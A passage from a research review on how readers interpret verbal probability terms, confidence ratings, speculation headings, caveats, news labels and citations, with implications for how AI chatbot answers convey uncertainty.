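The researchers then had to decide how to score a reader who was partly right. Suppose someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 per cent, when the scale says 5–20. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15. Together they stretch over 19 points, from 1 to 20. The overlap is therefore 10/19, or 53 per cent:

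overlap = points the two ranges share ÷ points from the lower minimum to the higher maximum

When the ranges don't touch, the score is negative. A reader who takes "likely" (55–80) to mean 85–95 scores −5/40, or about −13 per cent.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this measure too harsh. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75 is entirely inside the official range, yet scores only 15/25, or 60 per cent. An analyst who writes "likely" means that the estimate falls somewhere between 55 and 80, so a reader has made no mistake by being more precise. Mandel and Irwin therefore scored the share of the reader's own range that lies inside the official one. This reader now gets 100 per cent, and the one who said 1–15 gets 10/14, or 71 per cent. (The formula printed in their paper subtracts the two lower limits in the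 wrong order and would give that second reader 100, but their definition in words gives 71.)

The two measures suit different purposes. A reader who thinks "likely" always means 78–80 per cent scores 8 per cent on the original measure and 100 per cent on the new one. The original is fair for checking whether readers know the scale, and the new one for checking whether they stay within the range it gives the word. Even a perfect score on the new measure doesn't mean that the reader and the analyst have the same probability in mind, since the analyst might have meant 57 per cent.

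| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure | Best estimate inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

With words alone, readers matched about a third of the intended meaning by one measure and half by the other. The formats rank in the same order by both measures, and brackets beat words alone by a similar margin (34 points or 31). This result is fairly solid, because it also held when Mandel and Irwin treated faulty data differently. They dropped answers in which the lowest value exceeded the highest, whereas the original researchers had put the values in order. They also left some blanks empty that the original researchers had filled with zeros.

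The table and tooltip seem to have helped so little mainly because many people never looked at them. Only 47 per cent of those with the link clicked it, typically for two of the eight sentences, and 46 per cent said they had used the tooltip, for between four and five sentences on average. The researchers had added an instruction pointing out the tooltip because only 4 of 12 people in a pilot had noticed it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer without such an instruction would presumably check even less often.

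Among people who did look, overlap was 44 per cent for those given the table and 49 per cent for those given the tooltip, still well below the bracket group. It is therefore hard to blame the poor results entirely on people who didn't look. These figures aren't a fair test of the scale itself, though, because people who click may be more careful readers to begin with.

This experiment was a very easy test of brackets, because it asked participants what the authors meant by "likely" and the sentence contained the answer. Even so, 18 per cent of best estimates fell outside the printed range. Some participants may have instead answered how likely they thought the event was. Someone could also score perfectly without believing the report.

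Readers had more trouble with the negative terms. "Unlikely" had the worst overlap, and best estimates varied much more for the two negative phrases than for the two positive ones (standard deviations of about 21 points and 13 points). Wintle and colleagues suggest that "likely" makes people think of reasons why something will happen, while "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening without naming an alternative. People who were better with numbers tended to agree more with the scale (a correlation of 0.25).

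### Why climate readers agreed less

David Budescu and colleagues had already run similar experiments with sentences from IPCC reports and got worse results. Mandel and Irwin report that, in a survey covering 24 countries, average overlap was 18.5 per cent when participants had a link to the panel's table and 33.6 per cent when the sentences included numbers in brackets. Participants opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

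An earlier survey by Budescu's group measured the share of each person's best estimates that fell inside the panel's ranges. The average was 21 per cent with words alone, 19 with the table and 30 with brackets. So the table, the usual way of explaining such a scale, had no detectable effect. On average, people took "likely" to mean 54 per cent and "unlikely" to mean 44, although the scale is supposed to leave a wide gap between the two terms.

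The IPCC's scale is probably part of the problem. Its ranges overlap, and the top and bottom ones are narrow, so a reader who thinks "very likely" means 85 per cent is wrong under the IPCC's rules but right under the US ones. The scale's notation may also contribute, and would be easy to fix. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people gave answers further from the middle when they saw both ends of a range, such as "66–100%", than when they saw only "> 66%".

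Readers' opinions may also affect how they interpret hedges. Budescu's group found that interpretations of the climate terms varied with political ideology and beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for the intelligence sentences, but they asked only one general question about politics. If people read "very likely" as weaker when they dislike the claim, a glossary won't do much to stop them, though brackets at least make the discrepancy obvious.

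The samples also differed, and people who sign up to hear about a research project may be unusually willing to study a scale. The wording of the two standards may therefore not explain the whole difference.

### Building the scale from readers' own usage

An organisation could ask readers what the words already mean to them and base its scale on their answers, instead of teaching them a new one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They asked Americans for the lowest, best and highest probability they associated with each of four phrases, then turned the answers into ranges in two ways.

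The simpler method uses only the best estimates. It plots the estimates for each phrase as a curve and places the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves cross. Where the curves for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" cross, for example, the number is equally likely to stand for either phrase.

The other method uses each person's whole range. A probability scores 1 if it is the person's best estimate, 0 if it is their lowest or highest value, and between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the range. For someone who says that "likely" runs from 50 to 90 with a best estimate of 70, a probability of 60 scores 0.5. The researchers average these scores over everyone and again put the boundaries where neighbouring curves cross.

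This second method gave 0–15 per cent for "very unlikely", 15–40 for "unlikely", 40–75 for "likely" and 75–100 for "very likely". Ho and colleagues then compared these ranges with British and Australian readers' interpretations of IPCC sentences. About 43 per cent of the readers' best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27 per cent (Britain) and 25 per cent (Australia) for the IPCC's own ranges, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table.

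Some of that gain comes from widening the ranges. The new range for "very likely" is 25 points wide, while the panel's is 10. Oddly, the new scale also allows a scientist to call an event with a 42 per cent chance "likely". It has only four phrases and no term for an even chance, so one of them had to cover the middle. This shows the danger of relying on usage alone, because if many readers are confused about a word, a scale fitted to their answers will include the confusion.

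Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, deriving ranges from 34 Canadians and testing them on 27 British analysts. The better of their two full scales contained 79 per cent of the British analysts' estimates, compared with 53 per cent for the US ranges and about 56 per cent for those of Britain's defence intelligence service. The new scales did no better than the US ranges when the researchers left out the two outermost phrases, "remote chance" and "almost certain". The US ranges then contained 81 per cent of the estimates, and the new scales 78 and 79 per cent.

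The US scale's poor result therefore came from its extremes, and the method seems to have made these look worse than they were. Analysts rated how well each multiple of ten fitted a phrase, so no single best-fitting value could fall between 1 and 5 per cent, the US range for "remote", or between 95 and 99 per cent, the range for "almost certain". They would have missed those ranges almost regardless of what they thought the words meant.

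Wintle and colleagues also built scales from their participants' usage, and these were fairly close to the US standard. Agreement was almost perfect for "roughly even chance". At the ends of the scale, people took "almost no chance" to mean a somewhat higher probability than the standard sets, and "almost certainly" to mean a somewhat lower one. This is an obstacle to letting readers define the terms, because an organisation that deals with rare disasters needs a phrase for 1 per cent even if the average reader has none.

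### Words, numbers or both?

Mandel and Irwin tested whether probability words add anything to the numeric ranges in brackets after them, using NATO's scale and 1,202 participants. Each participant read one forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die). It gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the word with its range, or as the range alone, such as "a 60%–90% chance". Everyone saw the scale beforehand, though some of those given only the word saw a version without numbers.

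Readers who saw the numerical range gave estimates that matched the scale better than those who saw only the word, and adding the word to the range made no measurable difference. The median estimates from readers who saw only the word were close to 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had seen the scale moments earlier. Those who chose to look at the scale again before answering did better, but still worse than readers whose forecasts included numbers.

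Much of this came from people who answered exactly 50. Slightly more than a tenth of the words-only group gave 50, or very nearly 50, as their best estimate and both limits, as if they had no number in mind for the phrase. With the people who answered 50 removed, the median estimates fell inside NATO's ranges. The forecast was about half the civilians, which may have put 50 per cent in people's minds. People who saw numbers also read about half the civilians and seldom answered 50, but they had a better number to use.

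The bracket format has a flaw that the agreement scores don't measure. In "likely (55–80%)", the numbers define the word, but Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader may take them for the analyst's estimate of the particular event. An analyst who thinks the chance is 75–85 per cent has to choose between "likely" and "very likely", and neither label's range matches that estimate. Mandel and Irwin therefore suggest that organisations consider reporting ranges alone, which would let the analyst simply write "75–85%".

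The usual argument for using words instead of numbers is that numbers look more exact than the knowledge behind them, which is a reasonable worry. In the fixed-vocabulary version of the lake passage, the golf-course claim has "a roughly even chance (45–55 per cent)", but nothing the writer knows about the golf course justifies a range of only ten percentage points.

But here the vocabulary creates the false precision. A writer free to choose any range could write 20–80 per cent, which would accurately show how little anyone knows. "May have" is vaguer still, and readers have to guess its limits. Even the colleagues who had agreed on "serious possibility" interpreted it as anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and each could believe the others meant the same thing.

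Organisations can get used to numerical forecasts. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where Barnes, who later wrote about the trial, promoted forecasts such as "very unlikely (1/10)" between 2004 and 2011. Staff resisted at first, partly because percentages might suggest that someone had calculated them. Barnes reported that they adjusted and that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements. His account deserves some caution because he introduced the change, but it covers eight years, which is longer than experiments usually last.

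Numbers also let people check a forecaster's record. If someone says "70 per cent" on a hundred occasions, about seventy of the events should happen. No one can check "may well" this way. Some writers may prefer words for that reason. Words are also easier to produce, and someone who has never thought in odds may struggle to give a number.

Hedges also influence readers' decisions in ways that the probabilities they convey don't explain. In a study that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given both phrases the same probability. Kent noted in 1964 that a 30 per cent chance of something dangerous is important news, but that calling it "improbable" encourages people to forget it. A glossary doesn't remove this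 effect. Numbers reduce it, but people still find "chance of success" more attractive than the matching "chance of failure".

Both Wintle's group and Mandel and Irwin found that less numerate people agreed less with the official scales. Giving these readers words instead of numbers may not help them, because they have to learn that a familiar word has a technical meaning, and that meaning is a number.

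Stacked hedges cause further trouble, even when each has a fixed value. Kent gave the example "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 per cent, the strict result is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, which almost no writer means. Writers usually add "we believe" out of modesty, and Kent wanted readers to ignore it and take the odds from "likely". Chatbots could easily produce such combinations, and a reader who knew the fixed scale would still be unsure which hedge to count.

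For AI answers, the evidence favours printing the range beside the claim over linking to a glossary. Even if every reader understood "likely" to mean 55–80 per cent, the claims a language model labels "likely" might be true more or less often than that.

### What a probability leaves out

Kent's essay opens with an intelligence officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer first says there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is about as close to fact as intelligence gets. The officer then says the airfield is "almost certainly" military. Nobody has confirmed this, but only military aircraft are parked there and the buildings match those of known bases. Finally, the officer says the owners will "probably" extend the runway and use the field for strategic bombers.

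Kent describes that last judgement as made almost without evidence. The owners may not have decided yet, so there may be nothing to find out. On Kent's scale, the officer's "probably" means about 75 per cent, as it would if it rested on a dozen reliable reports. Two readers could therefore agree on the number without knowing whether they were reading speculation.

The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the claim. At Lake Tessen, a new water sample could easily change the estimate of someone guessing about the fertiliser from general knowledge, but it might barely change the estimate of a chemist who had reached the same odds after testing dozens of samples.

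Kent's office seems to have found odds of limited use when it had to produce figures with almost no evidence. It avoided the word "estimate", called the results "intelligence assumptions for planning", and said where the evidence stopped. It also overprinted a warning in red on one set of tables, in case someone separated them from the accompanying text. These labels and warnings did not give the probability that the figures were right, which nobody could have known.

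Some vocabularies define their terms by evidence. The photo-interpreters of Kent's day called a building's function "suspect" when there were some signs of it but not enough to name it with any certainty. "Possible" meant that the evidence made one function reasonable and more likely than the others, and "probable" meant that the evidence was strong and the alternatives looked doubtful. Kent complained that their "possible" matched "probable" on the scale he had drawn up with Foster. This kind of scale is more useful than a list of odds for identifying speculation, but outsiders already read its words as odds. The cancer agency's "probably carcinogenic" confuses people in the same way.

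Intelligence agencies now try to fill the gap with a separate confidence level (high, moderate or low), meant to reflect the basis for a judgement. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, the US agencies' own college, gives two invented examples. Analysts could plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but saying with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade would be nonsense, because weak evidence can't make anyone almost certain.

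The two ratings are linked at the ends of the scale but can vary independently in the middle. An even chance can rest on excellent knowledge, as with a fair coin, or on hardly any. Readers need the extra rating most when the probability is middling, because someone with no idea tends to give that answer too.

The confidence levels have caused a lot of confusion in practice. According to a National Intelligence University paper, a 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence without defining it. The agencies agreed on three levels but not on what should count towards them. All of them looked mainly at the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default in many products. Senior readers complained about sentences that contained both a likelihood and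 a confidence level, which led to the rule against combining them. According to the paper, the rule did not end the confusion. One analyst thought the agencies were using one scale to express things that "require at least two scales".

In a 1976 trial, the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave the probability of a judgement as a percentage and its confidence in the source material as a letter. The agency later dropped the experiment, but using different kinds of symbol avoids at least one problem, because "B" doesn't sound like a probability the way "high confidence" does.

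The IPCC also lets its authors rate the evidence itself on two three-point scales, one for its amount and quality and one for the level of agreement among experts, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement". A confidence scale draws on both, as *Uncertainty* (2022) explains, and the likelihood scale is separate. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of the panel's special reports, says that critics have found the framework inconsistently applied and the distinctions between its scales unclear. It also found that IPCC authors were increasingly using confidence terms.

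That trend may not be good for readers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "(medium confidence)" after a general statement seems to add no more than "we think that". A reader can't tell from those two words whether the studies are few, poor or in conflict. "Limited evidence" is plainer and gives information that a probability leaves out. If the golf-course sentence were marked "likely, limited evidence", the county would know that the writer leans towards blaming the fertiliser and that someone still needs to test the water.

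## Does it help to put speculation in a section of its own?

If a writer hedges ten guesses one by one, readers can miss or misjudge any of the hedges. A single heading, such as "Speculation", can cover all ten. Some institutions already separate guesses in a similar way, though for different reasons.

### Journals, intelligence reports and forum essays

eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, lets authors add an optional "Ideas and Speculation" subsection to the discussion of their results. Its editors explained that discussion sections used to contain plenty of speculation but had come to hold only the safest conclusions, because reviewers commonly told authors to remove ideas that the data didn't yet support well. The editors agreed that papers should keep such ideas distinct from conclusions. But they thought authors and readers both lost something when the people who knew the data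 best couldn't say what they suspected it meant. Members of the editorial board disagreed about whether the journal needed the change.

Reviewers check the subsection only for factual errors, clarity and relevance to the paper. The journal also excludes some kinds of speculation from it, especially anything readers could take as a suggestion for clinical practice. Presumably the editors doubted that a heading would stop a doctor from acting on a promising guess.

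The subsection lets authors include speculation they would otherwise have had to cut, so a heading like this can lead to readers seeing more guesses. Similarly, a chatbot told to include a "Speculation" section in every answer would probably produce guesses to fill it, even when the question had a settled answer.

ODNI's directive requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements statement by statement, but it doesn't require separate sections. Splitting a report into fact and speculation could be awkward, because analysts also have to put their main message at the start, and that message is often a judgement.

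The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion based on intelligence, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds. Under these rules, an official who recommended banning fertiliser on the golf course at Lake Tessen would have to write that the recommendation assumes fertiliser reached the lake, that the ban won't protect the fish if it didn't, and that a water test could help settle the question. Putting the assumption in a separate section for speculation doesn't show that the recommendation depends on it unless the writer says so.

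Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, often open an essay with a note on its "epistemic status". For the lake passage, the note might be "Epistemic status: I know lakes in general but have never sampled this one." Such a note takes one line and can include details that a probability leaves out, such as how long the author has worked on the question. But it covers the whole essay, so it casts the same doubt on the textbook sentence about warm water as on the guess about the golf course.

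### What a heading does to reading

A separate section could help because readers see one clear signal and apply it to everything below. But they may skip the section, much as most people with a link to a table of probability terms never opened it. They may also read it without connecting it to claims elsewhere. If the official's recommendation on page one depends on the guess about fertiliser on page three, under "Speculation", a reader could easily think the recommendation is well founded.

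SARA, a theory of text signals by Lemarié and colleagues, holds that a signal affects reading when its information matters to the reader's goals and is easy to use. It also predicts that a signal's influence will generally weaken as it covers more text, because its connection to any one sentence becomes less direct. A "Speculation" heading should therefore work better over three sentences than over three pages, though this is a prediction and not an experimental result.

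There is a little evidence on headings that state a section's purpose. In an experiment that Lemarié and colleagues describe, people read a long text under time pressure, knowing they would have to recall its main points. Every section had a numbered heading, except that in one version two sections were headed "summary" instead. Readers of that version remembered more from those two sections. So people do use such headings to decide where to spend their time. But these readers had good reason to look for summaries, and someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot may have equally good reason to skip a section headed "Speculation".

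Setting a passage apart can also make it seem more important. In another experiment from the same group, a row of asterisks before a paragraph made people much more likely to pick out statements from it as important, even when the paragraph was a minor part of the text. In a 1986 study, people read a sentence more slowly and remembered it better when it was labeled with its function. Readers can find a doubtful statement more believable two days after reading it, and a heading that makes speculation more memorable could add to this effect unless they remember the heading too.

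Headings that name a topic can improve understanding. *Caption it! The impact of headings on learning from texts* (Prinz-Weiß and König, 2023) tested 51 students on five science texts of about 500 words each. Half the students saw a question as a heading above every paragraph, and the others saw no headings. For each text, they afterwards answered three questions about details and three that required inferences. Students who saw headings got 1.54 of the three inference questions right on average, compared with 0.82 for the others (d = 1.00). They also did somewhat better on details (1.82 against 1.50), but that difference could be due to chance.

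The students also predicted how many inference questions they would get right. Those without headings overestimated by 0.42, while those with headings were close to accurate. A marker of speculation should make readers more cautious, but the students with headings predicted slightly higher scores (1.44 against 1.24, a difference that could be chance). Their predictions were more accurate because they had understood more.

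Headings also affect which parts of a text people remember. *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996) reports two experiments with 139 students. Signals such as headings often did not change how much the students recalled, but did change what they recalled. *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, also by Lorch and Lorch, reports that headings helped people recall unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. When people wrote summaries, headings made them more likely to include a topic only if the text had discussed it briefly.

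If purpose headings work the same way, a summary would be more likely to include two sentences of speculation if they had their own heading. That would help people who read only the summary if it kept the word "speculation", but harm them if it didn't.

*Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies* reports an experiment in which students read a text on twelve topics. Students who saw headings, and students who had learned to build a mental outline, remembered the topics and their organisation better than students with neither headings nor training. Readers can outline a text's topics without headings, but they can't work out which claims are speculative by reading more carefully, so a "Speculation" heading has to supply that information.

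### Moving a guess or adding a caveat

In the version of the lake passage with separate sections, the golf-course sentence moves under the heading "Speculation". A writer could instead leave all three sentences where they were and add a fourth:

> *Limitations:* This account is limited by the lack of any examination of the fish or any test for fertiliser.

Both versions have a section about doubt, but only moving the guess there marks it as a guess. If the writer adds a caveat there instead, the guess still looks like a fact, and readers have to work out that the missing test affects the third sentence, the missing examination affects the second, and neither affects the first.

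The best experiment on such sections is a randomised trial of added caveats, reported in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014). It used abstracts from 30 systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question and weigh them together. All 30 reviews favoured the treatment. The participants were 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. Each read one abstract, with or without a short passage on the limits of the evidence, and rated their confidence in the results from 0 to 10.

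The added passage made practically no difference to average confidence, which was 4.6 without it and 4.4 with it. The estimated fall was 0.19 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 0.37 to a fall of 0.74. Yavchitz and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of one point. A fall that large is unlikely given the interval, but a smaller fall or a slight rise remains possible.

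The other ratings were consistent with this. Confidence in the conclusion averaged 4.1 without the passage and 4.0 with it, and clinicians in both groups gave the same rating (3.8) for whether the results might influence their practice. They rated the reviews slightly more rigorous with the passage (4.4) than without it (4.1), though this difference could easily be chance.

These passages had a median length of 27 words. They began "This review is limited by" and came just before the conclusion, which did not change. In one abstract, on bladder and urinary-tract cancer, the added passage said that the studies were small, that none was blinded and that two had closed early. The next sentence still concluded that a treatment "significantly increases the likelihood" of a response. Readers might reasonably have supposed that the authors had already allowed for these problems.

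The readers were also unusually hard to influence. About half had written a systematic review, so they probably knew that small, unblinded studies are common. Even without a caveat, their confidence was below the middle of the scale. Someone with no medical training might have learned more from the passage, although only another trial could show this. The clinicians may also have been more interested in the subject than most, since the researchers had invited 4,807 people to recruit these 300.

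The caveats that Bott and colleagues tested lowered ratings of how confident the researchers seemed, but the clinicians were rating their own confidence. A clinician could notice the caveat, agree with it and still give the same rating. The trial didn't measure whether readers noticed the passage, so we can't tell whether they missed the caveat or noticed it without changing their rating.

The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that a closing paragraph of caveats will make expert readers more cautious about the claims above it. It is much weaker evidence about moving speculation into its own section, because every claim in the abstracts kept its place and wording. Most of the passages also described weaknesses in the studies behind a result, not guesses that went beyond it. Seven of the 30 abstracts had no headings, so the caveat in those was just another sentence. The result would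 count against a speculation section if it happened because readers skip anything headed "Limitations", but the trial can't show whether they do.

Chatbots can easily produce both kinds of section. An answer that states a guess as fact and ends with "some of these points remain uncertain" has the same structure as the abstracts in the trial, but gives even less information because it doesn't name any weakness.

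### Labels on news and opinion

Newspapers have long tried to separate opinion from news, but on a website, often only a word above the headline shows the difference. *Story labels alone won't restore trust* (Manafy, 2019) summarises an experiment by the Center for Media Engagement, a research group, that tested whether readers notice such labels. One group read an article with a label above it, such as "opinion", another read one with an explainer inside the story that gave the label and its definition, and a third saw no label.

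| Label shown | Correctly recalled it | Could not recall whether there was one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 63% |
| Above the story | 24% | 58% |
| Explainer inside the story | 66% | 24% |

A label above the story left people almost as unsure as no label. When the researchers asked what the label had been, most people believed it was "news". This is a bad default, because readers who miss the word "opinion" will tend to treat the article as reporting. Readers who miss a "Speculation" heading would presumably take the speculation as fact.

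The explainer did much better, but it was placed differently from the ordinary label and also included a definition, so the result doesn't show which difference helped. Neither label changed how far people trusted the article. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) seems to describe the same research, and adds that people who saw the explainer were better at saying what the label should be. So a label can help readers classify an article without changing how credible they find it. With speculation, that would be only a partial success, because readers who know a claim is a guess should usually believe it less firmly than an established fact.

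Readers may not look at these labels. In an eye-tracking study, 250 US college students seldom looked at the cues that two large newspapers used to mark article types, usually the word "analysis" above the headline.

Readers may also have little practice with labelled text. When students at the Reporters' Lab examined 49 US news organisations, only 20 labelled article types anywhere on their websites, and 16 of those did so only in the opinion section. The labels also varied, with some sites using "editorial" and others "commentary" or "column". A chatbot that used the same heading for speculation in every answer would give people a chance to learn it, though they might start to ignore it.

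Unlike the experiments above, the dissertation *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online* found that opinion labels made news sources seem more credible, because they helped people distinguish opinion from news. In a second study, making the labels more prominent had no effect when several sources appeared together. The results may differ from those of Peacock and colleagues because people judged the source instead of a single story. If the finding carries over to AI answers, putting guesses in their own section could make people trust the system more, and with it the claims outside that section. This would be good only if the system had sorted its claims correctly.

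### General and specific warnings

A section heading covers more than a tag on one claim and less than a warning about the whole text. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared tags with general warnings in an experiment with 2,994 Americans. Apart from a control group, each participant saw nine political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, six of them false. Some participants first saw a general warning about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them. Some saw four of the six false headlines with a tag that said either "Disputed" or "Rated false" and named two fact-checking organisations. Others saw both or neither. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

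| Warning | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | no detectable change |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | no detectable change |

The figures for false headlines in the two tag rows cover only tagged headlines. The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, so it didn't widen the discernment gap. The tags mainly lowered belief in the false headlines they were attached to. Without any warning, 29 per cent of people rated the false headlines as at least somewhat accurate, compared with 19 per cent with a "Disputed" tag and 16 per cent with a "Rated false" tag. Showing people the general warning first didn't make the tags work better.

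The test favoured the tags because they came right before the question, while the general warning came earlier. The tags were also always right and cited outside fact-checkers. A language model labelling its own guesses lacks that authority, and "speculative" is a weaker label than "false". But the result is still a strong argument against relying on a note at the top of a long answer, at least when the answer mixes facts with guesses. If everything in the answer is a guess, the note correctly applies to every claim.

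A speculation section could work like either kind of warning. Readers can doubt the right sentences, as they did with the tags, if they keep track of where the section starts and ends. But if they remember only that the answer contained some speculation, they might become suspicious of the whole answer.

Other research on specific warnings is harder to apply because "specific" has several meanings. Clayton and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang in which a specific warning reduced the lasting influence of false information more than a general one did, though neither removed it. That specific warning explained how misinformation can go on affecting people after a correction, rather than marking a particular claim. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer compared generic warnings with warnings about a particular topic, which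 can still leave readers to find the doubtful sentences themselves. Among 1,105 Americans, they found no direct overall effect on how well people told true information from false.

A label's effect also depends on what it describes. In an experiment with posts on Twitter, tags identifying an account as state-affiliated media had no effect on belief in its false claims, apparently because people rarely noticed the tags. Fact-check labels on the claims did reduce belief.

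Experiments with AI advice complicate the case for specific markers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law-school admissions test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad. A control group saw the plain advice. One group also saw a standing disclaimer encouraging people to check the advice, another saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a third saw advice that didn't state the answer directly.

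Of the three methods, only the disclaimer made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting affected reliance the least, which is the opposite of what the fact-check tags would suggest.

One likely reason is that the highlights marked uncertainty about the next word, which a model can have without being unsure of the claim. Many people don't know the difference. The disclaimer also recommended an action, which a highlight doesn't. Still, each person answered only two logic questions, and the interventions mostly lowered reliance on good advice along with bad. People's confidence also tended to rise more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice. A general warning can apparently work better than a poor specific marker, but these results don't show that it works better than a good one.

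Bo and colleagues tested only one kind of disclaimer, and there is less evidence on where to put one. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts on finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, a plain or bold one at the end, or none. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the three positions ranged from 3.23 to 3.40, with no significant effect of placement. But people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 on average, so the question can't have measured the disclaimer's influence as intended. One participant's comment may be more informative than the ratings. They said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. A "Speculation" section could leave the same impression.

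### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have directly compared putting speculation in its own section with hedging it inline, in either AI answers or human writing. Experiments on caveats, opinion labels and false headlines are each partly relevant, but none had readers judge the same guesses in both formats.

Testing whether a separate section helps wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could write a set of long answers that mixed established facts with guesses, some of which later turned out to be true. One group would read the guesses in place with hedges, another would read them under a "Speculation" heading, and a third would read them unmarked. For each claim, participants would say how firmly they believed it and whether the writer had presented it as established. Asking again two days later would show whether people remember the heading better than hedges such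 as "may have".

The comparison would also need to control for wording, because a writer who moves "may have made the die-off worse" under a "Speculation" heading has marked the guess twice. A fourth group could see both markers. Some of the answers should include a recommendation that depends on a guess, like the proposed fertiliser ban. A separate section would put the doubt farther from the recommendation than inline hedges would. The researchers could ask participants whether the county should ban fertiliser before anyone has tested the water.

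## Do citations show readers which claims are established?

Citations mark the claims in a text that are supposed to have support. Chatbot users probably see them more often than any other structural marker, such as a "Speculation" heading for guesses. Ouyang and Narechania examined nine chatbots in July 2025 for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), and all nine put references inside their answers.

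### What a citation can tell a reader

A citation can indicate that a source exists, that it deals with the same subject as the claim, that it supports the claim, and that it is reliable. Presumably, the county water log cited in the lake passage exists, deals with the same subject and is reliable, but doesn't support the claim, since it doesn't record what killed the fish.

A citation count shows at most that sources exist. Citation density, the number of citations per claim or per word, rises as much when a writer cites an irrelevant page as when they cite a conclusive experiment. It also rises when a writer cites ten news stories that repeat one press release, although the evidence is still a single study. Someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

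The number of citations may also depend on the product. Ouyang and Narechania asked each chatbot the same 30 questions several times. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references and DeepSeek 2.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten every time, which the researchers attributed to a fixed setting. Because Claude's count never varied, it could not show readers how well established an answer was.

A citation doesn't necessarily show where a model got the claim, either. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on a model that looks up documents before answering. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

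Missing citations are just as ambiguous. The golf-course sentence has none because the writer was guessing, but writers also leave out citations for things everyone knows. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audited the AI Overviews in Google's search results using medical questions, and found that about a fifth of the 24,060 statements were factual claims without a citation. Some of these may be textbook medicine and others guesses, but a reader can't tell which from the missing citation.

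### Do citations raise trust?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, the researchers cut them to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address on hover.

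Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw addresses taken at random from other people's questions. The software found even the "valid" citations after ChatGPT wrote the answer, and they didn't necessarily support it.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After allowing for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less. Answers with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none, which is weak support for the paper's claim that even random citations raise trust.

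People checked citations, meaning they moved the mouse over the number, in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 per cent). Of the 197 people who had citations, 83 checked at least one. Nobody knows how many people, if any, opened a cited page. People with five citations were more likely to check than people with one, perhaps partly because the mouse is more likely to pass over one of five numbers by accident.

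This makes the lower trust in random citations hard to explain. Someone who never moved the mouse over the numbers couldn't have known the addresses were random. People checked too few answers, and rated those too similarly to the rest, to account for a drop of 0.27 points across the whole group. People in the random group may have been less trusting to begin with. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. So this experiment is poor evidence that readers can tell relevant citations from irrelevant ones.

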